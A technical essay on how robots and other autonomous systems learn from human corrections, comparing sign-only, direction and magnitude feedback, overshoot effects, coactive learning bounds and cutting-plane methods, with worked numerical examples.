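# Sign-only versus magnitude feedback when humans correct autonomous systems

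## What do the direction and the size of a correction tell a machine?

Robots, vehicles and other autonomous machines can learn from human corrections. A person watching the machine carry out a task changes what it is doing, and the machine adjusts its later behaviour to fit. Every correction has a direction (left, more, slower), and many also have a size, such as the force of a push or how far someone turns a wheel. Designers disagree about whether a machine should learn from both or from the direction alone, largely because some believe that people tend to overcorrect.

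A robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a desk, above a laptop, when the person at the desk pushes the arm to one side. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to study what a robot can learn from a push. The direction is easier to interpret than the size. The person wanted the cup further from the laptop, and a program that tracks that distance can register this. But if the push moved the arm 20 centimetres, the sensors record the same distance whether the person wanted that much clearance or only 10 centimetres. The extra 10 could have come from alarm at seeing coffee over a keyboard, or from leaning on a stiff arm that gave way all at once.

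The direction of a correction can also be wrong. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) point out that someone who pushes a robot arm to bring a mug closer to the table may also tilt the mug by accident, because an arm with many joints is awkward to move in only one way. Ignoring the size of that push would not remove the accidental tilt from the correction.

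### Which corrections have a size

The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) separates corrective feedback, which shows a robot how to improve an action, from evaluative feedback, which rates how well the robot did. The arm's program could work out from a score of three out of ten that the path over the laptop was bad, but not which way to move. A push and the other channels below all supply that direction, but they differ in how much else they record.

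| Channel | What the machine can record | Does it include a size? |
|---|---|---|
| Push on the arm | Force or joint torque, over time | Yes |
| Joystick, including full takeover | Deflection, and how long the person holds it | Yes, up to the limit of the stick |
| Steering wheel | Angle | Yes |
| Key press | Which key | Not from a single press |
| Spoken "to the left" | Words | No, or only roughly |

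The last two rows are less clear-cut than they look. When people press a key five times or hold it down, a program can measure the size of the correction by counting or timing the presses. A designer can also discard the size of a joystick correction by recording only "left".

A spoken correction can include a rough size, as in "tilt down a little bit", an example from *No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023). In that paper's system, speech narrows the directions in which the gripper can move, and the person sets the size of the movement with a joystick. After the person speaks, the program computes a new mapping from the joystick's two axes to the gripper's six degrees of freedom (three of position, three of rotation), and the person then uses the joystick to carry out the tilt. The gripper's movement is $\hat a = Bz$, where $z$ is the position of the joystick and the matrix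 $B$ is determined by the words and the state of the scene. The columns of $B$ are perpendicular and have unit length, so the length of the movement equals the length of the joystick's deflection.

### What a size can stand for

The obvious reading is distance: a bigger push asks for a bigger change. Losey and colleagues build this reading into their method. Their program takes the planned path $\xi_r$ and bends it into the path that the person supposedly intends,

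$$\xi_h = \xi_r + \mu A^{-1} U_h,$$

where $U_h$ is the push at the moment of contact, $A$ determines how the bend spreads to neighbouring points of the path, and $\mu$ sets how large a bend a given push produces. Twice the force gives twice the bend. But $\mu$ is a setting of the program, and the person at the desk never sees it.

The same paper's model of the person suggests a somewhat different reading. In the model, people weigh the improvement they get against the effort of pushing, which is $\lambda$ times the square of the force. In the simplest case, where each unit of force $u$ brings the same improvement $g$, the best force maximises $gu - \lambda u^2$, so $u = g/(2\lambda)$. The size of the correction then reflects how much the person cares divided by how tiring it is to push. A stronger person, whose $\lambda$ is half as large, pushes twice as hard for the same preference.

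Urgency may also affect the size of a correction. A person who sees an arm diving towards a glass bowl (an example from Cui and colleagues) will presumably shove harder than one who merely prefers another route, even if both want the same clearance. Neither the bending rule nor the effort model has a separate term for urgency, so a panicked shove would count as a request for more distance or as a stronger preference.

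Then there is certainty. Someone who is sure may push firmly, and someone who is unsure may only nudge. Oddly, a robot can draw the opposite conclusion from a firm push. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have a robot estimate how well it can explain a correction before learning from it. In the version that Lourenço and colleagues use, the robot's confidence is

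$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u_H\|^2 - \|u_H^*\|^2\right)}.$$

Here $u_H$ is the actual push, $u_H^*$ is the smallest push that would have produced the same change in the properties of the path that the robot measures, and $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the push acts. If the robot does not measure distance to the laptop, and the push changes nothing else that it measures, the smallest sufficient push is zero and confidence is inversely proportional to the square of the force. Pushing twice as hard, perhaps because the robot did not respond the first time, cuts confidence to a quarter. If the robot does measure the distance and the push goes straight away from the laptop, the difference in the denominator is close to zero and confidence is high however far the push went. Confidence therefore falls when effort is wasted, but not when a push goes too far in the right direction.

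The machine itself may account for some of a correction's size. Losey and colleagues run their robot arm under impedance control, which makes it behave like a damped spring attached to its planned path. Once such an arm has settled under a steady push, its displacement equals the push divided by the stiffness, so an arm set half as stiff moves twice as far under the same push. Delay can also enlarge a correction. If a machine reacts half a second late, a person who holds the stick until the result appears will hold it half a second too long.

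The size of the correction that a learning program receives also depends partly on how the controller's movements are scaled. *Informing Real-time Corrections in Corrective Shared Autonomy Through Expert Demonstrations* (Hagenow, Senft and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that lets people adjust several aspects of a robot's automatic behaviour, including its path, the force it applies and the speed of a spinning tool. For each of these, a person or program has to decide how much change a given movement of the controller should cause.

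### A full direction, or one sign per axis

Directional learning uses the direction of a correction and ignores its size. There are two ways to do this, and they keep different amounts of information. Suppose the person moves the cup 6 centimetres to the right and 2 centimetres down. The correction is $(6, -2)$, and its size is $\sqrt{40}$, about 6.3 centimetres. One way is to divide the correction by its size, which gives $(0.95, -0.32)$. This keeps the full direction, still three parts right to one part down. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) uses directions of this kind.

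Sign-only learning keeps just a plus or a minus for each axis. The pair becomes $(+1, -1)$, a movement equally far right and down, about 27 degrees away from the direction the person pushed. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, use signals of this form in D-COACH, which trains a neural network from human advice. Each controlled quantity, such as the steering or the brake of a simulated racing car, gets a 1, a −1, or a 0 for "no correction".

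The distortion can grow with the number of axes. On a seven-jointed arm, a push that turns one joint a lot and the other six very slightly becomes seven signs of equal weight, which together point nearly 68 degrees away from the original direction. This doesn't happen if the person can give a zero for each joint they don't mean to correct. The original D-COACH paper, *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018), describes a form of training in which correcting one axis leaves the others as they were. That is simple with a keyboard, but force sensors rarely read exactly zero. A designer who wants signs from a push therefore needs a threshold below which a movement counts as zero, and applying that threshold uses some information about size.

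Signs have an advantage when the device scales movement incorrectly. If it triples vertical movement, $(6, -2)$ becomes $(6, -6)$. The full direction shifts to 45 degrees below horizontal, but the signs stay the same.

### Correcting an action, or the reason behind it

Machines also differ in what they change after a correction. Some learn a policy, the rule for choosing an action in each situation. With D-COACH, for example, a person who corrects the racing car on a bend changes how it steers there and, if the network generalises well, on similar bends.

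Other systems learn an objective function, the formula by which a machine scores possible behaviour. For the arm with the cup, the formula might add up three measured properties, called features, each multiplied by a weight that expresses how much it counts. These are the distance to the laptop, the height above the table and the tilt of the cup. After a push, the program changes the weights and uses them to plan a new path. Losey and colleagues explain why the program does this instead of just storing the bent path: if a person corrects the arm to pass closer to one table, it will also pass closer to a second table later.

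The size of a correction is easier to use when the machine is learning an action than when it is learning a weight. A steering correction of 6 degrees is in the same unit as the steering angle that the policy has to learn. A weight has no unit of length, so the machine can only use a 20-centimetre push to adjust it by assuming something about how hard people push for things they care about. Any error in that assumption causes an error in the weight.

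For policies there is a further choice, between absolute and relative corrections. In an absolute correction the person supplies the action to be taken, usually by taking over the controls. In a relative correction the person says how the current action should change. If a car steers 10 degrees left where its driver wants 4, the absolute correction is "4 degrees left" and the relative one is "further right". Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026), in *From Action Labels to Sets*, write the action that a relative correction implies as

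$$a^h = a^r + e\,h,$$

with $a^r$ for the robot's own action, $h$ for a direction of unit length, and $e$ for a small step that the designer fixes in advance. With a step of one degree the new target is 9 degrees left, and the driver will have to correct again. Some size always enters the calculation. A system that ignores the person's uses the designer's.

A relative correction can have a magnitude, although Li and colleagues define it as having none. The push on the arm, for example, changes what the arm is doing and has a definite force.

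### Overshoot

Overshoot, or over-correction, is a correction that points the right way but goes past what the person wants. If the cup passes 5 centimetres from the laptop and the person wants 15, a push of 10 centimetres is exact. A push of 14 overshoots but still helps, because it leaves the cup only 4 centimetres out instead of 10. If too far is as bad as too near, a push of more than 20 centimetres makes the result worse, because the cup ends up further from the desired path than it started. Once the robot has learned to pass at 14 centimetres, any push of more than 2 centimetres makes the result worse.

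*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) finds that earlier methods for learning from physical corrections commonly assume that the corrected motion is better than the original. Jin and colleagues object that people will find this assumption hard to satisfy. The range of correction sizes that improve the motion shrinks as the robot gets closer to the desired motion, so a person is most likely to break the assumption when the robot is nearly right. If a correction only has to point in an improving direction, half of all possible corrections qualify, however close the robot is to the desired motion.

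Discarding size therefore removes one source of error, but it also removes information. If the right distance from a laptop is 15 centimetres, "away from the laptop" is the same correction at 5 centimetres as at 14, although the first calls for ten times as much change. Li and colleagues, whose method accepts both kinds of feedback, treat an absolute correction as stronger evidence than a direction alone because they expect other good actions to lie near the one the person chose.

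Overshoot alone does not make the size of a correction worthless. If a person always pushes 40 per cent too far, she pushes 14 centimetres when she wants 10, and a system calibrated to her could divide by 1.4 to recover the intended distance. This would not work if her overshoot varied unpredictably from one push to the next. The case for ignoring size therefore depends on that variation at least as much as on whether people push too far on average.

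## How do systems learn from the size of a correction, and when does overshoot harm them?

Pushing a robot arm too far spoils one movement and may spoil later ones, depending on what the program learns from the push. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that turns a push into new weights for the arm's objective function. The program works out what the push implies for the rest of the planned path, measures how the corrected path differs from the original, and changes the weights in proportion to the difference.

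### From a push to new weights

A push acts on the arm at one moment, but the person usually wants a longer stretch of the path to change. The bending rule $\xi_h = \xi_r + \mu A^{-1}U_h$ spreads the push along the path. It builds on work by Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. Their program looks for a bend that yields to the person's force but adds as little jerk (sudden change in acceleration) as possible, and it leaves both ends of the bent stretch where they were. The solution is

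$$\tilde\gamma = \gamma + \mu\,\delta\,H f,$$

where $\gamma$ is the stretch of planned path, $f$ is the force, $H$ is a fixed smooth shape that is zero at both ends, and $\delta$ is the time between neighbouring points on the path. The program repeats this every $\delta$ seconds while the push lasts, so the bend grows with time as well as with force. If $\mu$ is 0.01 metres per newton-second, a steady push of 10 newtons bends the path by roughly 10 centimetres for every second it lasts. Someone who leans on the arm for two seconds because it is slow to respond gets about twice the bend of someone who leans for one.

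In *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections* (Zhang and Dragan, 2018), the correction is a moved point instead of a force. The person picks one point on a finished path and moves the arm by hand to where that point should have been. The program then finds the path that passes through the new point, keeps the original start and goal, and otherwise differs as little as possible from the old path. The result depends on how the designer measures that difference. One measure leaves every other point where it was, while another, which penalises changes in velocity, also moves the neighbouring points, with the shift tapering linearly to zero at both ends.

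This choice changes how much the program learns. Suppose a path has 11 points and the person moves the middle one 10 centimetres further from the laptop. Summed over the path, the distance gained is 10 centimetres under the first measure and 50 under the second, so the same hand movement counts five times as much. Zhang and Dragan found that wider spreading worked best with a smaller step size. In their simulations, wider spreading did well in simple scenes and worse in cluttered ones, where a wide bend disturbs features that the person did not mean to change. When 26 students corrected a real arm, tapered spreading gave clearly better paths than moving a single point in one test scene, and a marginally significant improvement in the other.

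Once it has two complete paths, the program adds up each feature along both and updates the weights:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + \eta\,\big(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big).$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the list of weights, $\Phi$ gives the feature totals of a path, and $\eta$ is the step size. If a push raises the total for distance from the laptop by 0.5 and the total for tilt by 0.1, and $\eta$ is 0.4, the weight on distance goes up by 0.20 and the weight on tilt by 0.04. A push twice as hard would change both weights by about twice as much. In Bajcsy and colleagues' system, the update runs at every time step during the push, so a long push causes many updates.

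Bajcsy and colleagues derive the rule from the same effort model as Losey and colleagues. The penalty for effort does not depend on the weights, so it drops out of the update, and a stronger person therefore moves the weights further. In the same derivation, the step size $\eta$ is the variance of the initial guess about the weights, so each correction moves them further when that guess is more uncertain. The rule does not check whether the new plan has reached or passed the corrected path, and the weights keep moving until the person lets go.

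The tilt in the example may have been an accident. Losey and colleagues therefore update only the feature that the person most likely meant to change, which in practice is the one that changed most. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, note that a correction can have many such side effects. Dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and alters its posture. They propose sometimes having the person move the laptop instead while the robot repeats the same motion, so that only the moved object can explain the change. Picking out the feature that changed most requires only the relative sizes of the changes. A full direction would roughly preserve these, but a plus or minus for each feature would lose them.

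In all three tasks of Bajcsy and colleagues' user study, people spent less effort and time correcting a robot that learned in this way than one that gave way to pushes and then returned to its old plan. The study did not include a robot that learned only from the direction of pushes, so the results support learning from pushes but do not show that their size helped.

### What the theory guarantees when feedback is poor

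The same update appears in coactive learning, which Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, developed with search engines and recommendation services in mind. A system proposes something, the user responds with something somewhat better, and the system adds the difference between their features to its weights. The user never has to supply the best answer. To analyse this, Shivaswamy and Joachims describe the quality of feedback with two numbers:

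$$U(\bar y_t) - U(y_t) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big(U(y_t^*) - U(y_t)\big) - s_t.$$

$U$ is the user's true score, $y_t$ is the system's proposal in round $t$, $\bar y_t$ is the user's correction and $y_t^*$ is the best possible answer. The correction has to close at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the proposal and the best answer. The slack $s_t$ is the amount by which it falls short of that. The system's regret is the average size of the gap over $T$ rounds, and it obeys

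$$\text{REG}_T \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t \;+\; \frac{2R\,\|w_*\|}{\alpha\sqrt{T}},$$

where $w_*$ is the true list of weights and $R$ is the greatest length that a list of features can have.

In the proof, each update adds a vector of length at most $2R$ to the weights. Because the proposal was the best one under the current weights, the added vector's dot product with those weights is never positive, so after $T$ rounds the weights have a length of at most $2R\sqrt{T}$. The dot product of the learned weights with the true weights $w_*$ grows by exactly the true improvement that each correction brings. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so the improvements add up to at most $2R\sqrt{T}\,\|w_*\|$. A system that still had a lot wrong after many rounds would keep receiving large improvements, and their sum would exceed this bound.

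The bound allows for considerable overshoot. If the score falls with the square of the distance from the position $c$ that the person wants, the theory applies, since $-(x-c)^2$ is a weighted sum of $x^2$ and $x$, plus a constant. Someone who corrects by $g$ times the error leaves an error of $|1-g|$ times the old one, and so closes a fraction $1-(1-g)^2 = g(2-g)$ of the gap in score. This fraction is 0.84 at both $g = 1.4$ and $g = 0.6$, so the guarantee is equally strong for a person who goes 40 per cent too far and one who stops 40 per cent short. In both cases, the second term of the bound is about a fifth larger than with perfect corrections.

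When $g > 2$, the correction makes things worse and some slack is unavoidable. If the average slack is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the upper bound never falls below 0.2 however many corrections the person gives, though the learner may do better than the bound.

Jin and colleagues also object to the bound because low regret describes how well the behaviour scores and does not show that the learned weights are approaching the true ones. This may not matter much for a robot that will only do similar tasks. But in a new scene, two sets of weights that had produced equally good paths could lead to different paths.

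Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, applied coactive learning to two robots, a PR2 doing household chores and a Baxter at a grocery checkout. Their method requires corrections to be improvements only on average. People could move one point of the path, by hand on the Baxter or on a screen for the PR2, or pick a better path from a ranked list. Someone who picks from the list doesn't set the size of the correction. The size of the update depends on how much the chosen path's features differ from those of the top-ranked path, and therefore on which paths the planner generated.

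Jain and colleagues also tested a rival program that treated every corrected path as the best possible one. It ranked paths much less accurately than their own program, and they attributed this to the contradictory examples it accumulated. The two programs also train differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that assumption. However, Jain and colleagues chose one of the rival's settings with hindsight, which should have helped it.

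### Takeovers as exact targets

When a person takes over the controls, it is natural to treat the correction as the right answer. The program can store each situation with the action the person took and train the policy to reproduce those actions, typically by minimising the squared difference. The guarantee for coactive learning does not automatically carry over to this approach. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) recasts coactive learning as matching the teacher's action, with a penalty for any mismatch. The resulting general bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it does not guarantee that average regret falls. The paper recovers the better rate only by using the fact that the score is a weighted sum of features.

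When a person overshoots during a takeover, the overshoot becomes part of the target the system learns from. For example, suppose a car steers 10 degrees left where its driver wants 4. She takes over and overcorrects by half, turning the wheel 9 degrees instead of 6, so the program stores "1 degree left". A policy that copies the latest takeover will steer 1 degree left next time. The driver now has 3 degrees to correct, again overcorrects by half, and steers to 5.5. Later takeovers give 3.25 and 4.375, and the steering settles on 4 after alternating between too far left and not far enough.

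If the program keeps all the stored actions and retrains on them, a flexible policy instead learns their average for that situation. With the same driver, it steers 1 degree left, then 3.25, 3.63 and 3.77. The swinging stops because the $n$th takeover counts for only $1/n$ of the average, but the bad first example stays in the data, so the policy approaches 4 degrees more slowly.

A real takeover lasts more than one action. A driver who swings too far also steers back, and the program stores both movements as correct for the situations where they occurred. A policy trained on them could learn to swing too far and then steer back.

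### When is one correction too large?

Suppose the cost is the squared distance from the position the person wants. The arm is $r$ centimetres away from it, and the person moves the arm by $m$ centimetres in a direction that is off by an angle $\varphi$. By the law of cosines, the new squared distance is

$$r^2 + m^2 - 2rm\cos\varphi.$$

This is smaller than $r^2$ only if $m < 2r\cos\varphi$. The best length is half that limit, $r\cos\varphi$.

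| Distance from goal, $r$ | Angular error, $\varphi$ | Corrections help if shorter than | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0° | 20 cm | 10 cm |
| 10 cm | 60° | 10 cm | 5 cm |
| 1 cm | 0° | 2 cm | 1 cm |
| 1 cm | 60° | 1 cm | 0.5 cm |

This is the simplest case of Jin and colleagues' point that the range of acceptable sizes shrinks near the goal. The formula also shows that aim and size interact. A push of 5 centimetres helps from 10 centimetres away even if its direction is off by 75 degrees. From 3 centimetres away, the same push helps only if it is aimed within about 34 degrees of the goal, and from less than 2.5 centimetres away it increases the distance to the goal in every direction.

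But the condition applies to the corrected motion, which the robot does not have to adopt in full. If the program moves its plan by only a fraction $h$ of the correction, the new plan is better than the old one whenever $hm < 2r\cos\varphi$. With $h = 0.2$, a well-aimed push of 5 centimetres improves any plan that is more than half a centimetre off, even if the push itself moves the arm to the wrong place.

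### Overshoot that shrinks with the error

What repeated overshoot does is easiest to follow in one dimension. Let the robot's plan be off by $e$, let the person correct by $g$ times the error, and let the program adopt a fraction $h$ of the correction. The new error is

$$e_{\text{new}} = (1 - hg)\,e.$$

Only the product $hg$ matters, so overshoot has exactly the same effect as a higher learning rate.

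| Person corrects by ($g$) | Program adopts ($h$) | Error multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × error | 0.5 | 0.5 | Steady approach |
| 1.4 × error | 0.5 | 0.3 | Faster approach |
| 1.4 × error | 1.0 | −0.4 | Swings, then settles |
| 2.5 × error | 0.5 | −0.25 | Swings, then settles |
| 2.5 × error | 1.0 | −1.5 | Diverges |

A program that applies only a small fraction of each correction learns faster from a person who overshoots by 40 per cent than from one who is exactly right. If the person's correction is $h$ times the true error and the program applies a fraction $g$ of it, the error grows only when $hg$ exceeds 2. In two or more dimensions, the correction can also point in the wrong direction. If it is off by an angle $\varphi$, the limit falls to $2\cos\varphi$, so at 60 degrees the error grows when $hg$ exceeds 1.

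Unpredictable overshoot does little harm here if it scales with the error. If $g$ varies independently from one correction to the next, the average squared error shrinks as long as $h$ times the mean of $g^2$ is less than twice the mean of $g$. For a person whose $g$ averages 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.7, that holds for every $h$ up to about 1.14. A program would still reach the right place, even though it could not tell what she intended from any single push.

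When a robot learns weights, $h$ depends on the step size $\eta$ and the task, so the designer does not set it directly. Suppose a path scores $\theta x - kx^2/2$, where $x$ is the clearance from the laptop, $\theta$ is the learned weight on clearance and $k$ is a fixed penalty on detours. The best plan is $x = \theta/k$. A push that adds $m$ to the clearance raises $\theta$ by $\eta m$ and the planned clearance by $\eta m/k$, so $h = \eta/k$. With $\eta = 0.4$ and $k = 1$, the robot adopts 40 per cent of each correction. If $k$ falls to 0.1, $h$ is 4, and the error triples and changes sign after each correction, even when every correction is perfectly accurate. Jin and colleagues warn that over-corrections near the desired motion can make such methods diverge. In this example the method diverges without any over-correction, because the step size is too large for the task.

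### Overshoot that does not shrink

People may be unable to make very small corrections. A stiff joint might not move until someone pushes fairly hard, or a program might ignore forces below a threshold. Suppose the smallest push that registers moves the arm 5 centimetres, the person corrects larger errors exactly, and the program shifts its plan by half of each correction. If the plan starts 12 centimetres out, the first two corrections reduce the error to 6 and then 3 centimetres. The person then has to push the arm 5 centimetres to correct a 3-centimetre error, which shifts the plan by 2.5 and leaves it 0.5 centimetres out. The next 5-centimetre push leaves the plan 2 centimetres off on the other side, and the one after that brings it back to 0.5. The plan keeps moving between these two positions for as long as the person keeps correcting.

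Someone who accepts an error of half a centimetre will stop correcting there. If people accept any error up to $t$, the plan can jump back and forth across the acceptable range only when its step ($h$ times the smallest push) is larger than $2t$. Lowering $h$ to 0.1 cuts the step to half a centimetre, but the robot then needs 18 corrections instead of three to get within half a centimetre of the goal.

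Steps that start large and shrink avoid most of this trade-off. In a variant of Shivaswamy and Joachims's algorithm, the step in round $t$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$. Averaging over all stored takeovers shrinks the steps as $1/n$. Bajcsy and colleagues keep $\eta$ constant, which makes sense for a robot that has to change course within a single 15-second movement. The steps also take time to shrink. Under the $1/\sqrt{t}$ schedule, a first step of 2.5 centimetres is still 1.1 centimetres at the fifth correction, and Zhang and Dragan's participants could give at most five corrections with each method.

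Once the error is smaller than the smallest possible push, every correction is the same size, whether the plan is off by 4 centimetres or a tenth of a centimetre. The size then doesn't show how far the robot still has to go, so a program that learns from it is in effect learning from direction alone, with a step length set by a stiff joint or a sensor threshold.

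## How can a robot learn what a person wants from directions alone?

A robot that moves its plan by the same distance after every correction can end up stepping back and forth across the right answer. It can avoid this without measuring how hard the person pushes, as long as it remembers which values earlier corrections have ruled out. Suppose a robot is looking for a single weight between 0 and 8, and the person's true value is 5.3. The robot tries 4, the person corrects it upwards, and the robot discards everything below 4. It tries 6, the middle of what remains, and she corrects it downwards. It tries 5, and she corrects it upwards. The true value must now lie between 5 and 6, so three corrections have narrowed the range from a length of 8 to a length of 1.

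This method, called bisection, halves the interval with each correction, so ten corrections shrink it to less than a hundredth of its original width. The robot's steps (from 4 to 6, to 5, to 5.5) get smaller regardless of how hard the person pushes. Jin and colleagues use a similar method to learn several weights at once. Theirs is a cutting-plane method, a search that discards the possibilities each correction rules out.

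### From a push to an inequality

The robot scores a plan with a cost function, where lower is better:

$$J(u,\theta) = \sum_{t} \theta^{\mathsf T}\phi(x_t,u_t) + h(x_{T+1}).$$

$u$ is the list of the robot's inputs at every time step (motor torques or steering angles, for example), $x_t$ is its state at time $t$, $\phi$ contains the features and $\theta$ contains their weights. The final term $h$ is a known cost, such as the distance between where the robot stops and where it should stop. In round $k$ the robot guesses that the weights are $\theta_k$ and carries out the plan $u_k$ that minimises the cost under that guess. The person watches and changes the input at some moment, and the program records the change as $a_k$.

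The assumption about the person is

$$\langle -\nabla J(u_k,\theta^*),\, a_k\rangle > 0,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true list of weights. The gradient $\nabla J$ describes how the cost changes when each input changes slightly, so its negative points in the direction that lowers the person's true cost fastest. The inner product is positive whenever the correction lies within 90 degrees of that direction. In the last section's simplest case, a correction of length $m$ made at distance $r$ from the goal helped only if $m < 2r\cos\varphi$. Now $\cos\varphi$ just has to be positive. The full push may even make the motion worse, provided that a very small push the same way would have made it better.

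The robot cannot check this condition, because it does not know $\theta^*$. But the cost is a weighted sum, so its gradient is linear in the weights. Jin and colleagues write it as $H_1\theta + H_2\nabla h$ and compute both matrices from the planned path and a model of how the robot moves. Putting this into the assumption gives

$$n_k^{\mathsf T}\theta^* + b_k < 0, \qquad n_k = H_1^{\mathsf T}a_k, \qquad b_k = a_k^{\mathsf T}H_2\nabla h.$$

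The program has the values of $n_k$ and $b_k$, so the correction gives a linear inequality that the true weights must satisfy. A push ten times as hard multiplies both $n_k$ and $b_k$ by ten, so the same weights still satisfy the inequality.

A small example has two weights and one input. An arm puts a cup down $u$ centimetres from a laptop, at a cost of

$$J = \theta_1u^2 + \theta_2u + (u-12)^2.$$

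The last term pulls the cup towards a coaster 12 centimetres away. The robot knows that $\theta_1$ lies between 0 and 2 and $\theta_2$ between −6 and 6, and it starts in the middle, at $(1, 0)$. Its best plan is then $u = 6$. The person's true weights are $(0.5, -3)$, which put the cup at 9 centimetres, so she pushes it away from the laptop. Her push means that the true cost falls as $u$ increases from 6:

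$$12\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 12 < 0.$$

The true weights give $6 - 3 - 12 = -9$, so the robot keeps them. It now discards every pair of weights on the other side of the line $12\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 12$, which removes half of the rectangle.

The line always passes through the robot's own guess, here $(1, 0)$. The robot chose its plan by minimising the cost under $\theta_k$, so the gradient of that cost is zero at the plan, and so is its inner product with any push. Hence $n_k^{\mathsf T}\theta_k + b_k = 0$. The person's direction determines the angle of the line through that point.

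The program never discards the true weights as long as every correction is valid. They lie in the starting region by assumption, and they satisfy the inequality that each valid correction produces. The program discards only weights that violate one of these inequalities.

### Where to put the next guess

With one weight, the robot guesses the midpoint of the interval, and either answer rules out half of it. With more weights, the person's answer cuts the region of possible weights at an angle the robot cannot predict. If the guess is near the edge of the region, the cut might remove nearly everything or only a thin slice. A guess near the middle avoids the worst cases, but the middle of a lopsided region can reasonably be defined in several ways.

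Jin and colleagues use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region. An ellipsoid is a stretched ball, $\{Bz + d : \|z\| \le 1\}$, with centre $d$ and a shape that the matrix $B$ determines. The program looks for the $B$ and $d$ that maximise $\log\det B$, and therefore the volume, subject to

$$\|Bn_j\| + n_j^{\mathsf T}d \le -b_j$$

for every cut $j$ so far, with similar conditions for the sides of the starting box. Each condition keeps the whole ellipsoid on the permitted side of one wall. The problem is convex, so standard software solves it quickly, and $d$ becomes the next guess.

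The centre of gravity has a better guarantee, since a cut through it always removes at least $1/e$ of the volume, about 37 per cent, however many weights there are. But it is slow to compute for a region with many faces. The centre of the largest ball that fits inside the region is quick to compute, but its relative position in the region changes when someone rescales a feature, for example by measuring clearance in centimetres instead of metres. The ellipsoid stretches with the region, so its centre keeps the same relative position.

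### How many corrections does this take?

For a region with $r$ weights, Jin and colleagues take a bound from Tarasov's 1988 work on inscribed ellipsoids: a cut through the ellipsoid's centre leaves at most a fraction $1 - 1/r$ of the volume. After $k$ corrections, at most $(1-1/r)^k$ of the original volume remains. The starting box fits inside a cube with sides of $2R$, and the search stops when the region is no larger than a cube with sides of $2\varepsilon$. Solving

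$$\left(1-\tfrac1r\right)^k(2R)^r \le (2\varepsilon)^r$$

for $k$ gives the most corrections the robot can need:

$$K = \frac{r\log(R/\varepsilon)}{-\log(1-1/r)}.$$

Jin and colleagues' simulated pendulum has four weights between 0 and 5, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the formula gives $4\ln 50 / 0.288 = 54.4$, which rounds up to a limit of 55 corrections. Their simulated two-jointed arm has five weights between 0 and 4, and the limit is 83. The other figures below use the same formula, with $1/e$ replacing $1/r$ for the centre of gravity.

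| Task ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) | Weights | $R$ | Limit, ellipsoid centre | Limit, centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | 5 | 55 | 35 |
| Two-jointed arm | 5 | 4 | 83 | 41 |
| Simulated drone | 7 | 8 | 199 | 67 |

Doubling the number of weights roughly quadruples the ellipsoid bound, because there is twice as much to learn and each cut removes about half as large a share of the remaining possibilities.

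The limits are higher than they need to be. The formula allows for a box with sides of 10, but the pendulum's box has sides of 5, and using its actual volume lowers the limit from 55 to 45. The robot also tends to behave correctly before its weights converge. In a pendulum simulation, the weights took about 20 corrections to converge and the motion about 10. Successful rounds in Jin and colleagues' 17-person user study took only a handful of corrections because they ended once the motion worked. A novice also taught a real Parrot Mambo drone to fly through a gate. The drone missed the gate on the right, then came in too low, then headed for the left pillar. After one correction for each error, it flew through on the fourth attempt. This was one run with one person, so it shows only that the method can work outside a simulation.

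### A small region can still be a long one

The region's volume does not measure how far the guess can be from the true weights, although Jin and colleagues treat $\varepsilon$ as an indicator of that distance. With two weights and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the search stops when the region's area is at most $0.2^2 = 0.04$. A region 4 units long and 0.01 wide has that area. The guess is at its centre, so the true weights may be 2 units away at one end, which is 20 times $\varepsilon$.

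Slivers are likely when all the corrections concern the same trade-off, as with the cup. The person wants the cup 9 centimetres from the laptop, and every pair of weights on the line $\theta_2 = 6 - 18\theta_1$ puts it there. As the planned distance approaches 9 centimetres, the cuts become nearly parallel to this line and leave a thin strip around it. If the robot's guess lands anywhere on the line, the person has nothing more to correct, and the robot may never learn which pair of weights is hers.

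This does no harm until someone moves the coaster to 20 centimetres. The robot would then put the cup at 14.3 centimetres with her true weights, $(0.5, -3)$, but at 17 with $(0, 6)$, which also gave 9 before. Jin and colleagues object to regret bounds because good behaviour does not prove the weights right, and this objection also applies to their own stopping rule. A designer could instead find the largest and smallest value that each weight can still take, using two small linear programs per weight, and stop only when all of these ranges are narrow.

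The bound of $1 - 1/r$ also needs checking. With one weight, it implies that nothing remains after a single correction, but bisection leaves half. With two weights, it implies that at most half the area remains. A triangle is a counterexample, and cutting a square along its diagonal produces one. The largest ellipse inside a triangle has its centre a third of the way up from the base. A cut through this point parallel to the base separates a smaller triangle with 2/3 of the height and therefore 4/9 of the area. If the person's correction rules out the smaller triangle, 5/9 of the area remains.

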